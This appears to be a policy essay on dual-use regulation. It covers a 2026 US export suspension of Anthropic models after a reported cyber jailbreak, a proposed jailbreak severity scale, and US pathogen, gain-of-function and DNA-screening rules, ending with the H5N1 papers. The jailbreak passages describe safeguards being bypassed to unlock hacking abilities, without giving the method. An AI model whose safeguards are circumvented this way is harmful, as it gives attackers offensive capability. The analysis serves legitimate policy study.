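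The jailbreak alone does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to approved organisations. One possible reason is a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports this suspicion, citing one unnamed person. Anthropic said the White House had not raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak. Others suspected the order was motivated by a grudge, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

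#### Suspending first and checking later

The general argument for acting broadly and quickly does not depend on who was right about the jailbreak. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice, because the government can stop the exports first and judge the technical merits afterwards. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) adds that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

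Wrongly suspending a model on a company's servers is easier to undo than wrongly leaving it running, because a government can restore the model in a day but can't recall the exploits people have made with it.

A suspension still does harm, and the harm grows while the reason for the suspension weakens. On the first evening, officials had an alarming report, which the company disputed. Within days, specialists could run the same tests on rival models. Meanwhile, defenders lost a tool for finding flaws, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangers, lost access to systems it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The argument for precaution is therefore stronger for a suspension of days than for one of weeks.

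Hoefer also points out that governments may gradually move towards broad controls because these are easier to apply. To decide whether a model adds to an adversary's options, an agency must know what every other model can currently do. Checking whether the model has a sensitive capability at all is much easier, but nearly every frontier model has at least one.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

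### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter. These letters usually concern particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

Lutnick's letter rested on two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the export regulations, a catch-all for items that might go to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

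Section 744.22 depends on both use and user, but the department applied it to two whole models regardless of either. It required a licence for a Canadian programmer as well as for a Russian intelligence officer. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, says the department did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds that ignores country and use.

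The letter also relied on the idea of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, giving controlled blueprints to a visiting German engineer in California can count as exporting them to Germany. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

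It is much less clear what a company releases when its model answers a question. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three candidates: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Export law applies most naturally to the model weights because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

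The models' answers do reach users, and some may themselves be controlled technology, which could justify controlling particular answers about cyberattacks. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter instead named the models, and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone develop.

The government's own past statements count against the order, which cut off access to the models. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long held that remote use of software is not an export, and in 2016 it added that merely potential access to technology is not a release. A user who prompts Fable 5 sees the reply but not the weights, architecture or code that produced it.

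The government might answer that a model's replies can reveal the technology indirectly. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to Claude. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with recovering a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can do this with much effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make object code a deemed export, distillation is a weak reason to treat access to a model as one.

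The pending bill suggests the same conclusion, since Congress would have less need to give the Bureau power over remote access if it already had it. But legislators sometimes confirm powers an agency already claims. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

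#### The lawsuit of 23 June

Legion LegalTech, a customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users. The company asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime.

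Legion argued that no statute authorised the order (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*), and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from sanctions imposed under the president's emergency economic powers.

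The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the court does not appear to have ruled. Courts usually decline to decide a dispute once the order that caused it is lifted, so this case may never settle whether answering a prompt is an export.

### The model, the users and the missing check

The shutdown may have involved mistakes about which item to control, which users to restrict and whether anyone could tell those users apart from others, and each mistake would need a different remedy.

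Whether Fable 5 was the right model to control depends on what the jailbreak unlocked. If it gave only what weaker models already offered, Fable 5 was the wrong model to control, or the government should have controlled its rivals as well. If the jailbreak was a step towards the underlying model's full abilities, treating Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike was reasonable, because only the safeguards separated them. Further testing can resolve this, and Anthropic's results favour the view that Fable 5 was the wrong target.

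The choice of which users to restrict was harder to defend on either view. Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone will misuse a hacking tool. The order covered British safety testers and Anthropic's own engineers, but did not restrict American criminals. Export law is designed to keep technology from foreign rivals, so it could not deal with domestic misuse of the same jailbreak. The law firm Steptoe notes that global firms following the order literally might also have had to assign tools to employees by citizenship instead of role.

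Even a rule that picked the right group of users would not have helped if Anthropic could not identify them. ISACA, an association of IT professionals, points out that an online service can restrict access by location more easily than by nationality. Anthropic had no means of checking nationality and only hours to comply, so it could obey the order only by cutting off all users, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

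The second letter dealt with both problems for Mythos 5. It exempted organisations, which the government could vet, and extended the exemption to their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort an approved company's staff by nationality. This would not have worked for Fable 5, which had hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic's count in Kahn.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

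- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is how many kinds of target or task the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow technique exposed a critical flaw in very widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Amazon's finding would probably get that rating, because Anthropic's tests showed that other models could do the same things.

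Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Rating jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding which to fix first, but it has the usual problem of a rising baseline, since the same jailbreak rates lower as other tools improve.

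A severity score also doesn't determine how a government should respond to a jailbreak. Rasser proposes that Congress create a review agency with graded remedies. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a fix and monitoring, a moderate one to tighter access and more logging, and a high-risk one to temporary restrictions. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order.

The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim. Rasser argues that this deadline is feasible, even though developers take months to test their own models, because the agency would check one specific claim against results it already held from a pre-release review. Any emergency restriction would lapse unless the agency validated the claim and explained its decision in writing within 30 days. A 72-hour check that began when Lutnick's letter arrived would have finished on 15 June, the day before the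 Washington talks reached an impasse.

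## Biosecurity rules on pathogens, experiments and DNA orders

A scientist developing a vaccine and a terrorist preparing an attack may want the same virus. The United States has tried to deal with this through rules about organisms and experiments, and checks on people who order DNA. The rules about organisms work much like an export list, except they apply to possession as well as transfer.

### The Select Agents list

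The Select Agents and Toxins List names the viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. A law passed in 2002, soon after someone mailed anthrax spores in the United States, requires the health and agriculture departments to keep the list and review it every two years.

Any laboratory that wants to hold, use or transfer a listed agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the two departments run together. It must control access to its rooms, keep an inventory and assess site risks. Everyone with access needs an FBI background check. Violations can bring up to 10 years in prison, according to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a report by an expert committee that advised the government.

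Holding a listed agent without registering is an offence even if the holder hopes to cure the disease, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone planned an attack. The National Research Council regarded these rules as largely a tool of law enforcement. After the anthrax letters, investigators tried to trace every laboratory stock of the strain involved, but because records were patchy, the results were slow to arrive and imprecise. Registered laboratories must now record who has access to an agent and where each sample goes.

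The list makes some distinctions within a species. Agents that need the strictest security are in Tier 1, and small amounts of some toxins are exempt. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* sets out a procedure for excluding attenuated strains, which have lost much of their ability to cause disease and are often used as vaccines. A laboratory can apply to have such a strain excluded, and the programme consults experts and published studies to decide whether it still poses a severe threat. The laboratory has to show that it does not, and any new experiments this requires may have to follow the select agent rules.

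Officials consider economic damage, intelligence reports, public perception and whether treatments exist, as well as biology, when deciding what goes on the list. Two equally deadly microbes can therefore have different labels.

### How listing can weaken defences

Restricting pathogens by species can leave a country more vulnerable to the diseases they cause. Regulators are more likely to list an agent that has no vaccine or treatment, but listing it makes one harder to develop. Scientists who can choose what to study may prefer a microbe that doesn't require an FBI check or a locked inventory.

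Anthrax research may show this effect. The bacterium needs both a toxin and a protective capsule to cause full disease. In 2010 scientists could study the toxin in a common weakened strain that was exempt from the rules, but the rules covered every strain with a capsule. Papers on the toxin outnumbered papers on the capsule by about six to one, although capsule components had shown promise as vaccines. Nobody can count the experiments that laboratories never attempted, and scientists may have had other reasons to prefer the toxin.

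The rules can also lead laboratories to destroy evidence. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed organism in a patient's sample must destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory, and some laboratories reportedly destroyed whole collections when the rules took effect. Investigators use such collections to trace the source of an outbreak, so the law may have made some biological crimes harder to solve, although it was partly intended to help solve them.

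Species names are only a rough guide to danger. Strains of one species can differ greatly in how sick they make people. Bacteria also exchange genes, so an unlisted relative can sometimes cause much the same disease as a listed species. Danger also depends on the population exposed, since smallpox would have been a far less effective weapon when most people had been vaccinated against it.

Smallpox is a good candidate for a list of restricted pathogens. The virus no longer circulates, so restricting laboratory stocks cuts off nearly the only source, and few laboratories have a legitimate need for it. Listing is less worthwhile for a bacterium that occurs in soil or livestock, because a determined attacker has other sources and the restrictions burden many honest researchers.

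#### Five agents leave the list

Congress accepted part of this argument in 2018. It told the agriculture department to consider whether listing an agent would substantially harm research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. The department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service applied this test along with the older ones in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024). Five agents came off the list on 16 January 2025: three species of *Brucella*, African horse sickness virus and a mildew that attacks maize and sugar cane.

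*Brucella* bacteria cause brucellosis, mainly in livestock and wildlife, and sometimes infect people. In the public consultation, 44 comments supported removing the security label from all three species, and two opposed removing it from one or more of them. APHIS agreed that the rules had burdened researchers, including those working on vaccines for wild animals. It judged a bioterrorist attack with *Brucella* unlikely, and noted that antibiotics are widely available and human deaths are rare. Although the label has been removed, farmers and vets must still report the disease, and the recommended laboratory precautions remain the same.

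The decision on African horse sickness was closer. One commenter objected that the disease kills a high proportion of infected horses and that no vaccine was available in the United States. APHIS replied that the law also required it to consider how likely an attacker was to use the virus and what the consequences would be. The virus is hard to spread deliberately because it depends on insects, and other countries have vaccines. So even this list of organisms depends partly on an estimate of likely use, as the chemical schedules do.

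APHIS (2024) predicted that the removals would greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics. This is still a forecast, but in making it the agency conceded that listing had held the work back. The correction was slow, since the agency had first asked for comments on removing these agents in March 2020.

An emergency can speed up changes to the rules. In June 2024, during an outbreak of H5 bird flu, APHIS exempted H5 viruses from the select agent rules for three years to help laboratories respond, according to *Validation of chemical inactivation methods for Select Agent compliance*. Work with these viruses had become much more useful, and the label no longer suited the circumstances.

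The same review also tightened some controls. It moved Nipah virus, which can spread between people and kills a high proportion of those it infects, into Tier 1 (Federal Select Agent Program, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, 2024).

### Classifying a sequence and predicting its danger

The Select Agent rules rely on a list of names, which works only if people can tell what each name covers. This became harder once companies could make DNA to order, because the rules apply to some complete viral genomes even if nobody has turned them into a living virus. A company may have only the DNA sequence to examine. The government therefore asked the National Research Council whether officials could identify a select agent by predicting an organism's properties from its genetic sequence.

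The committee said no, and did not expect the answer to change in the foreseeable future. To explain why, it ranked such predictions by difficulty. The easiest is working out what a single protein does. Predicting how several genes work together is harder, and predicting the behaviour of a whole organism in a controlled environment is harder still. The hardest is predicting whether a microbe causes disease, because that depends on how it interacts with its host and surroundings. The National Research Council concluded that actual experience with a biological agent was the only reliable guide to its danger.

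Whether an agent is listed can depend partly on a country's vaccine supplies or an intelligence agency's suspicions. A genome contains no information about either, so better biology would not have solved the whole problem.

The committee did think that software could classify sequences. A classification system determines whether a new genome is similar enough to that of a known select agent to count as the same agent, without predicting what the genome would do. The National Research Council describes each species as a "cloud" of related sequences, since natural strains differ and laboratories create more variants. Specialists would collect examples from inside the cloud and the closest sequences outside it, such as those of vaccine strains, and draw a boundary between them.

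This would give companies and police a clear answer, but the boundary would be partly a convention, so a genome inside it might not produce a working virus and one outside it might still be dangerous. Covering all 82 agents then on the list would have taken several thousand sequence profiles and a small permanent staff. The committee recommended that the government define the boundaries clearly and weigh this method against its cost, but did not recommend adopting it.

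Some of the report's assumptions are now out of date. It called the design of entire genomes science fiction, and argued that people cannot design a sequence if they cannot predict what it does. Protein design has since become routine, and it was recognised with a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked. The researchers had to test the designs to find out which, so experience still mattered. But the committee had expected new threats to consist largely of genes already found in nature, and a classification system will work less well if that stops being true.

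#### The yellow flag

The committee also described a looser system for sequences that are not select agents but might contribute to a dangerous one. A central database would hold these sequences and the evidence about what they do. Scientific reviewers would put a "yellow flag" on any sequence that concerned them, and remove it if later research cleared the sequence.

A flag would not forbid anything. A DNA company that received an order for a flagged sequence might contact the customer to check that they were legitimate and knew the order could be dangerous. The company might also keep a record, or a university's safety committee might ask about the project.

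A system in which a match leads to a phone call can include many doubtful sequences without doing much harm to honest researchers, whereas one in which a match leads to prosecution needs a narrow and certain boundary. The committee expected predictions to improve gradually and to be suitable for a yellow flag system long before they were suitable for criminal law. It offered the yellow flag as a proposal to consider, again without recommending it, and acknowledged that sequence-based classification could itself have dual-use drawbacks.

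### From listed agents to experiments

The Select Agent rules control who may hold a microbe, but the danger in the most worrying research often comes from what someone does to the microbe. In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen spread more easily or help it evade detection. The committee wanted experts to review such work before it began, but did not propose banning it.

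The government's 2012 policy on risky research combined this idea with a list. A project needed special review only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and might produce one of seven effects. In 2014 a companion policy gave universities and other institutions a larger role. Federally funded scientists working with the listed pathogens had to report any potential for misuse, and their institution decided whether the work counted as "dual use research of concern", according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

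Requiring both conditions exempted much harmless work from review, but the same experiment could escape review if it used an unlisted microbe. Coronaviruses were not among the 15 agents. In 2014 the government separately paused funding for certain experiments on influenza viruses and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a health department panel to review the riskiest work.

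That panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let nearly all of them proceed unchanged (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). The agencies that funded the research decided which projects to send to it. Critics argue that work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology should have gone to the panel but never did. If they are right, leaving the funding agencies to apply the definition contributed at least as much to the failure as the definition itself.

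The 2024 policy covered a much wider range of organisms. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that it replaced a short list of dangerous pathogens with broad categories and gave more detail about which experiments would attract scrutiny. Its scope still depended on both the agent and the experiment. One part applied to specified groups of high-risk agents, and another to pathogens that could cause a pandemic, which it defined by their behaviour. A year later, just as the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement.

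| Policy | Agents covered | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Work that might produce one of seven effects |
| 2017 | Pathogens likely to spread widely and cause severe disease in people | Work expected to create, transfer or use enhanced versions |
| 2024 | Broad groups of high-risk agents, and pathogens with pandemic potential | Work that might produce specified effects or enhancements |
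| 2026 | Any harmful biological agent | Work that might produce one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society |

### The July 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July 2026, replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies but leaves the Select Agent rules in force. It describes the change as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

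The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. A project belongs in this category if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

1. The agent does more harm.
2. Immunity or a vaccine works less well against it.
3. It resists treatment or prevention, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate.
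5. It infects different hosts or tissues.
6. A population of people, animals or plants becomes more susceptible.
7. An extinct or eradicated agent exists again.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The examples include an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and the loss of trade in an important farm product.

This second condition sets nearly all the limits on what the policy covers, because the policy defines a biological agent as almost any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. Read literally, the definition includes bread mould. Changing which plants a mould can grow on would produce the fifth outcome, but would be forbidden only if someone judged that it could seriously harm agriculture or another important system.

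#### How a project moves through review

Every researcher applying for federal life sciences funding must assess the proposal and state in writing whether it is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. Research is "potentially dangerous" if it could lead to one of the seven outcomes but does not clearly belong in the banned category.

A researcher who thinks a project may qualify works with a review group at their institution on an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The group must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and the group then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.

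A single federal review body examines these documents and makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days. Its members include officials and outside specialists in fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. Agencies can request a faster review in a declared emergency or for work critical to national security.

After approval, the institution evaluates the work at least once a year. A scientist whose results suggest that the project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. These checks are useful because researchers may not be able to predict an experiment's outcome.

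A scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for new grants for up to five years. The review body may audit up to 25% of statements claiming that a project is not covered. Even a small fraction of that maximum would far exceed the rate at which American officials check exports to China.

#### Countries, private money and computers

The policy also bars agencies from funding life sciences research in a "country of concern", or by institutions or people of concern elsewhere abroad, whatever the experiment. Research in other foreign countries may need an assessment of the risk and of local oversight.

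The policy mostly does not cover private research. Institutions that receive federal money must report such work even if someone else pays for it, but those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. The policy also does not ban purely computational work, unless it involves an entity of concern. A scientist may therefore design a new agent on a computer, but the policy would cover a federally funded proposal to make it.

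Existing law might close the gap for private work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* suggests using the Select Agent statute, which applies regardless of who funds the research, and adding enhanced pandemic pathogens to the list by their properties instead of by name. The list already has an entry that depends on what scientists have done, since it covers certain hybrids of two SARS viruses that result from deliberate manipulation. A general definition by properties would be much harder to apply. Researchers would face criminal penalties for misjudging how transmissible a new virus might be, the kind of prediction the National Research Council considered unsuitable for such rules.

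### Vagueness and preparedness

ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, supports oversight of pathogen research but calls the new definitions broad and the line between dangerous and "potential" gain-of-function research ambiguous. The policy's wording is indeed ambiguous, since one category covers work with "a substantial risk" of an outcome and the other covers work that "could potentially" have it. The policy explains that experts should expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but gives no figure. Two careful reviewers could therefore classify the same experiment differently, and the classification determines whether it is banned or reviewed.

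The policy also contradicts itself on whether potentially dangerous work may go ahead. Its main table permits such work after review, but under the policy's definition, the required safety plan is not a way to allow it.

*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes two scientists with different worries. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intends to discourage infectious disease research in general.

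Others fear that the country will be less prepared for outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat illness, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-control specialist Brenna Doran asks what gap in the existing safeguards another oversight committee would fill. The 2017 panel's record is a partial answer, since an independent body that sees every flagged proposal is harder to bypass than one that waits for agencies to refer proposals.

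Officials say the critics have misjudged the policy's reach. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. It adds that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research. The department (HHS) promises to keep supporting vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. Jay Bhattacharya, who directs the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, emphasises in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the government has for the first time explicitly prohibited dangerous gain-of-function research.

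Scientists will respond to the incentives, even though the officials' intentions may be sincere. Failing to recognise a dangerous project can lose a laboratory five years of grants, whereas reporting a harmless one means paperwork and perhaps a three-month delay. A cautious university will therefore report too much, or steer its staff towards safer subjects. The risk of a possible ban can also discourage reporting. Clear examples from the funding agencies would reduce both problems.

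The policy gives agencies two conflicting deadlines for that guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier deadline and says that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous will remain paused until the agency's own requirements are in place.

### The grant suspensions of 2025

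Those paused projects are the best evidence of how an outcome-based definition works without a list. The executive order of May 2025 contained a similar definition and told agencies to suspend research that met it. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that experts immediately warned the wording was vague and could catch low-risk studies with high potential benefits. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) announced in June how the agency would carry out the order, and in July NIH suspended more than 40 awards.

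Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis studies among those suspended. Twelve had been flagged because they might make an agent resistant to treatment. The group says that most of the 22 used common techniques to find out how the bacterium already resists antibiotics or survives the immune system, and that others were trying to weaken it. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year. The bacterium was not one of the 15 agents in the 2012 policy, so a rule using that list would not have covered these studies.

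ASM (2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions had halted experiments tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. All these groups had an interest in keeping the grants, but NIH's own account supports part of their complaint. According to the statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at NIH's infectious disease institute identified every project that might fall under the definition, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, considered this inappropriate and ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies NIH reviewers had considered safe.

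NIH's defence is that the order covered potential cases and that a pause is not a final decision. The government could also make this argument for suspending first and checking later in its dispute with Anthropic over Fable 5. The argument is weaker for NIH because the projects had already passed safety and peer review, and NIH was still holding flagged work a year later.

Supporters of strict controls also objected. Britschgi reports that almost no virology projects were on the list. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition. He accused the staff responsible for virology of failing to report them. If both sets of critics are right, the order stopped research on drug resistance in tuberculosis but missed much of the work that had prompted it.

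The 2026 policy may do better because it adds a review body and audits that the 2025 process lacked. But the suspensions show that rules can still be over-inclusive without a list. The decision about what to cover moves from the people writing the list to those interpreting the definition, who disagreed within a single agency in 2025.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists can study a gene without obtaining the organism it came from. They send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. The company can therefore stop a dangerous order before the DNA is made, and many companies screen both the sequence and the customer.

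The provider's software screens a sequence by comparing it with databases of known genes and genomes. If it closely matches something dangerous, a staff member reviews it. The provider also screens customers by checking who is ordering, whether they belong to a real institution and whether their work explains the order. A fragment of a dangerous virus may be an ordinary purchase for a vaccine laboratory but alarming if the customer has no connection to biology. Customer screening is similar to the general purpose criterion for chemicals, which also depends on whether a peaceful purpose explains what someone has.

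Each check makes up for a weakness in the other. Screening only sequences would block vaccine developers or let through anyone whose order resembled nothing on file. Screening only customers would miss a respectable scientist who had misunderstood the risk of an experiment, or an insider with bad intentions. Companies can also reserve human review for the few orders that match something dangerous.

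A DNA provider normally cannot tell what a customer has ordered from other companies. The National Research Council suggested that companies might report orders for flagged sequences to a central system, which could detect patterns that no single company would see. The system would also collect commercially sensitive information about honest laboratories, so its operator would need to keep that information secure.

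#### Species or function

Specialists disagree about what should make a DNA sequence suspicious. One method is to find the organism whose DNA it most resembles and flag the order if that organism is on a control list. This is quick, and two companies using the same database should reach the same answer. But much of a dangerous microbe's genome serves routine functions such as copying DNA, and harmless relatives have very similar genes. Flagging every match wastes time and delays ordinary research.

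The species method also misses some dangers, because harmful genes occur in unlisted organisms. The National Research Council pointed out that even a plant toxin gene or a human immune gene, neither of which comes from a listed microbe, could in principle contribute to a weapon.

The alternative is to judge a sequence by function, meaning whether it helps cause disease or produce a toxin. This is closer to what makes an order dangerous, and would not flag harmless genes from listed organisms. But biologists often do not know what a sequence does. A gene may matter only in combination with others, and a sequence with no known relatives may have no known function. Companies could reach different conclusions about the same order.

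The 2010 report suggests a way to combine the methods. Classification by species can provide the clear line that a criminal law needs for complete genomes of select agents. Evidence about function can support a yellow flag for everything else, since a wrong flag leads only to a conversation with the customer. The committee's warning about prediction counts against a function-based ban, but much less against using functional evidence to decide which customers to contact. AI-designed sequences strengthen the case for looking at function because they can differ from the natural sequences that species matching relies on.

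#### The American rules

The Select Agent rules already apply to some synthetic DNA. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that they cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus or that encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin. The article identifies a large gap, though. For organisms, the rules cover only whole genomes, which leaves out most "sequences of concern", the shorter pieces that might contribute to a dangerous agent.

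For those pieces, the government has relied on guidance and conditions on its funding. Under a White House framework published in 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen orders and customers. This gave providers a commercial reason to screen, but it did not directly require them to check orders from private customers.

The executive order of May 2025 called for a revised or replacement framework by early August. In mid-September Britschgi reported that the White House had missed both this deadline and the one for its gain-of-function policy. The policy that followed in July 2026 binds federal agencies and the scientists and institutions they fund. It requires safeguards for the experiments these scientists propose, but imposes no general duty on DNA companies to screen what they sell.

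## Published research and open model weights

A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a sale, because it knows who is asking and has not yet shipped anything. A journal that prints the same sequence doesn't know who will read it, can't get the copies back if a reader turns out to be dangerous, and will probably never learn what any reader did with them. User-based rules need a recipient to check, and use-based rules need someone who can see the use or at least ask about it, so neither kind works once the information is published.

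The publisher therefore has to make one decision for all readers. In the earlier example of ten malicious users among 10,000, checks that let through most honest users and few malicious ones are no longer available, so the only options are open release and a ban. Anyone who wants a result between the two has to change the item before release or delay releasing it.

Waiting to publish can be valuable because publication is permanent and withholding is not. Suppose, for illustration, that a publisher sees an 80% chance that a release will do 10 units of net good and a 20% chance that it will do 30 units of net harm. Releasing now is worth 2 units on average (8 − 6). If a year of testing would reveal whether the release would be harmful, and the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth 7.2 units, because the publisher can withhold a harmful item. If the testing would reveal nothing,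 waiting and then releasing anyway is worth only 1.2 units. A delay is generally worthwhile only if someone uses it to learn something or to prepare defences, and it is much less valuable if someone else is about to publish the same thing.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely passes between people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had produced mutations that let the virus spread among ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for humans. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached similar results, and the US government had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to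 *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. In December it recommended that the journals publish them without the details of the methods, and that authorised researchers receive the full versions. The board worried that someone could use the details to build a virus that would cause a pandemic deadlier than the one of 1918. The health department agreed with the recommendation. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research.

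The board was in effect proposing to limit knowledge to approved users. This required someone to decide who qualified, a secure way to deliver the details, and a way to stop recipients from passing them on, none of which existed. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting of flu researchers, journal representatives and officials concluded that redaction was not viable for these papers because nobody could set up such a system quickly across many countries' laws. The participants preferred full publication after a delay.

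Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused this kind of experiment. They announced in January that the pause would last 60 days, but it lasted about a year. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that 40 researchers supported it. The pause gave the authors time to revise and better explain their papers. Fouchier's team, for example, made clear that ferrets which caught the mutated virus through the air had not died of it.

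At the end of March the board changed its advice after reviewing the revised papers. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously, but Fouchier's only by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The split vote suggests that members still disagreed about the danger, but by then they no longer had a middle option and could only vote for or against publication.

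*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes how the White House issued its policy on risky research on 29 March 2012, while the argument was still going on. The policy moved the check to an earlier stage. Before an experiment begins, officials can still inspect the laboratory and attach conditions to the grant. By the time Fouchier had a manuscript, he had already described the work at a conference.

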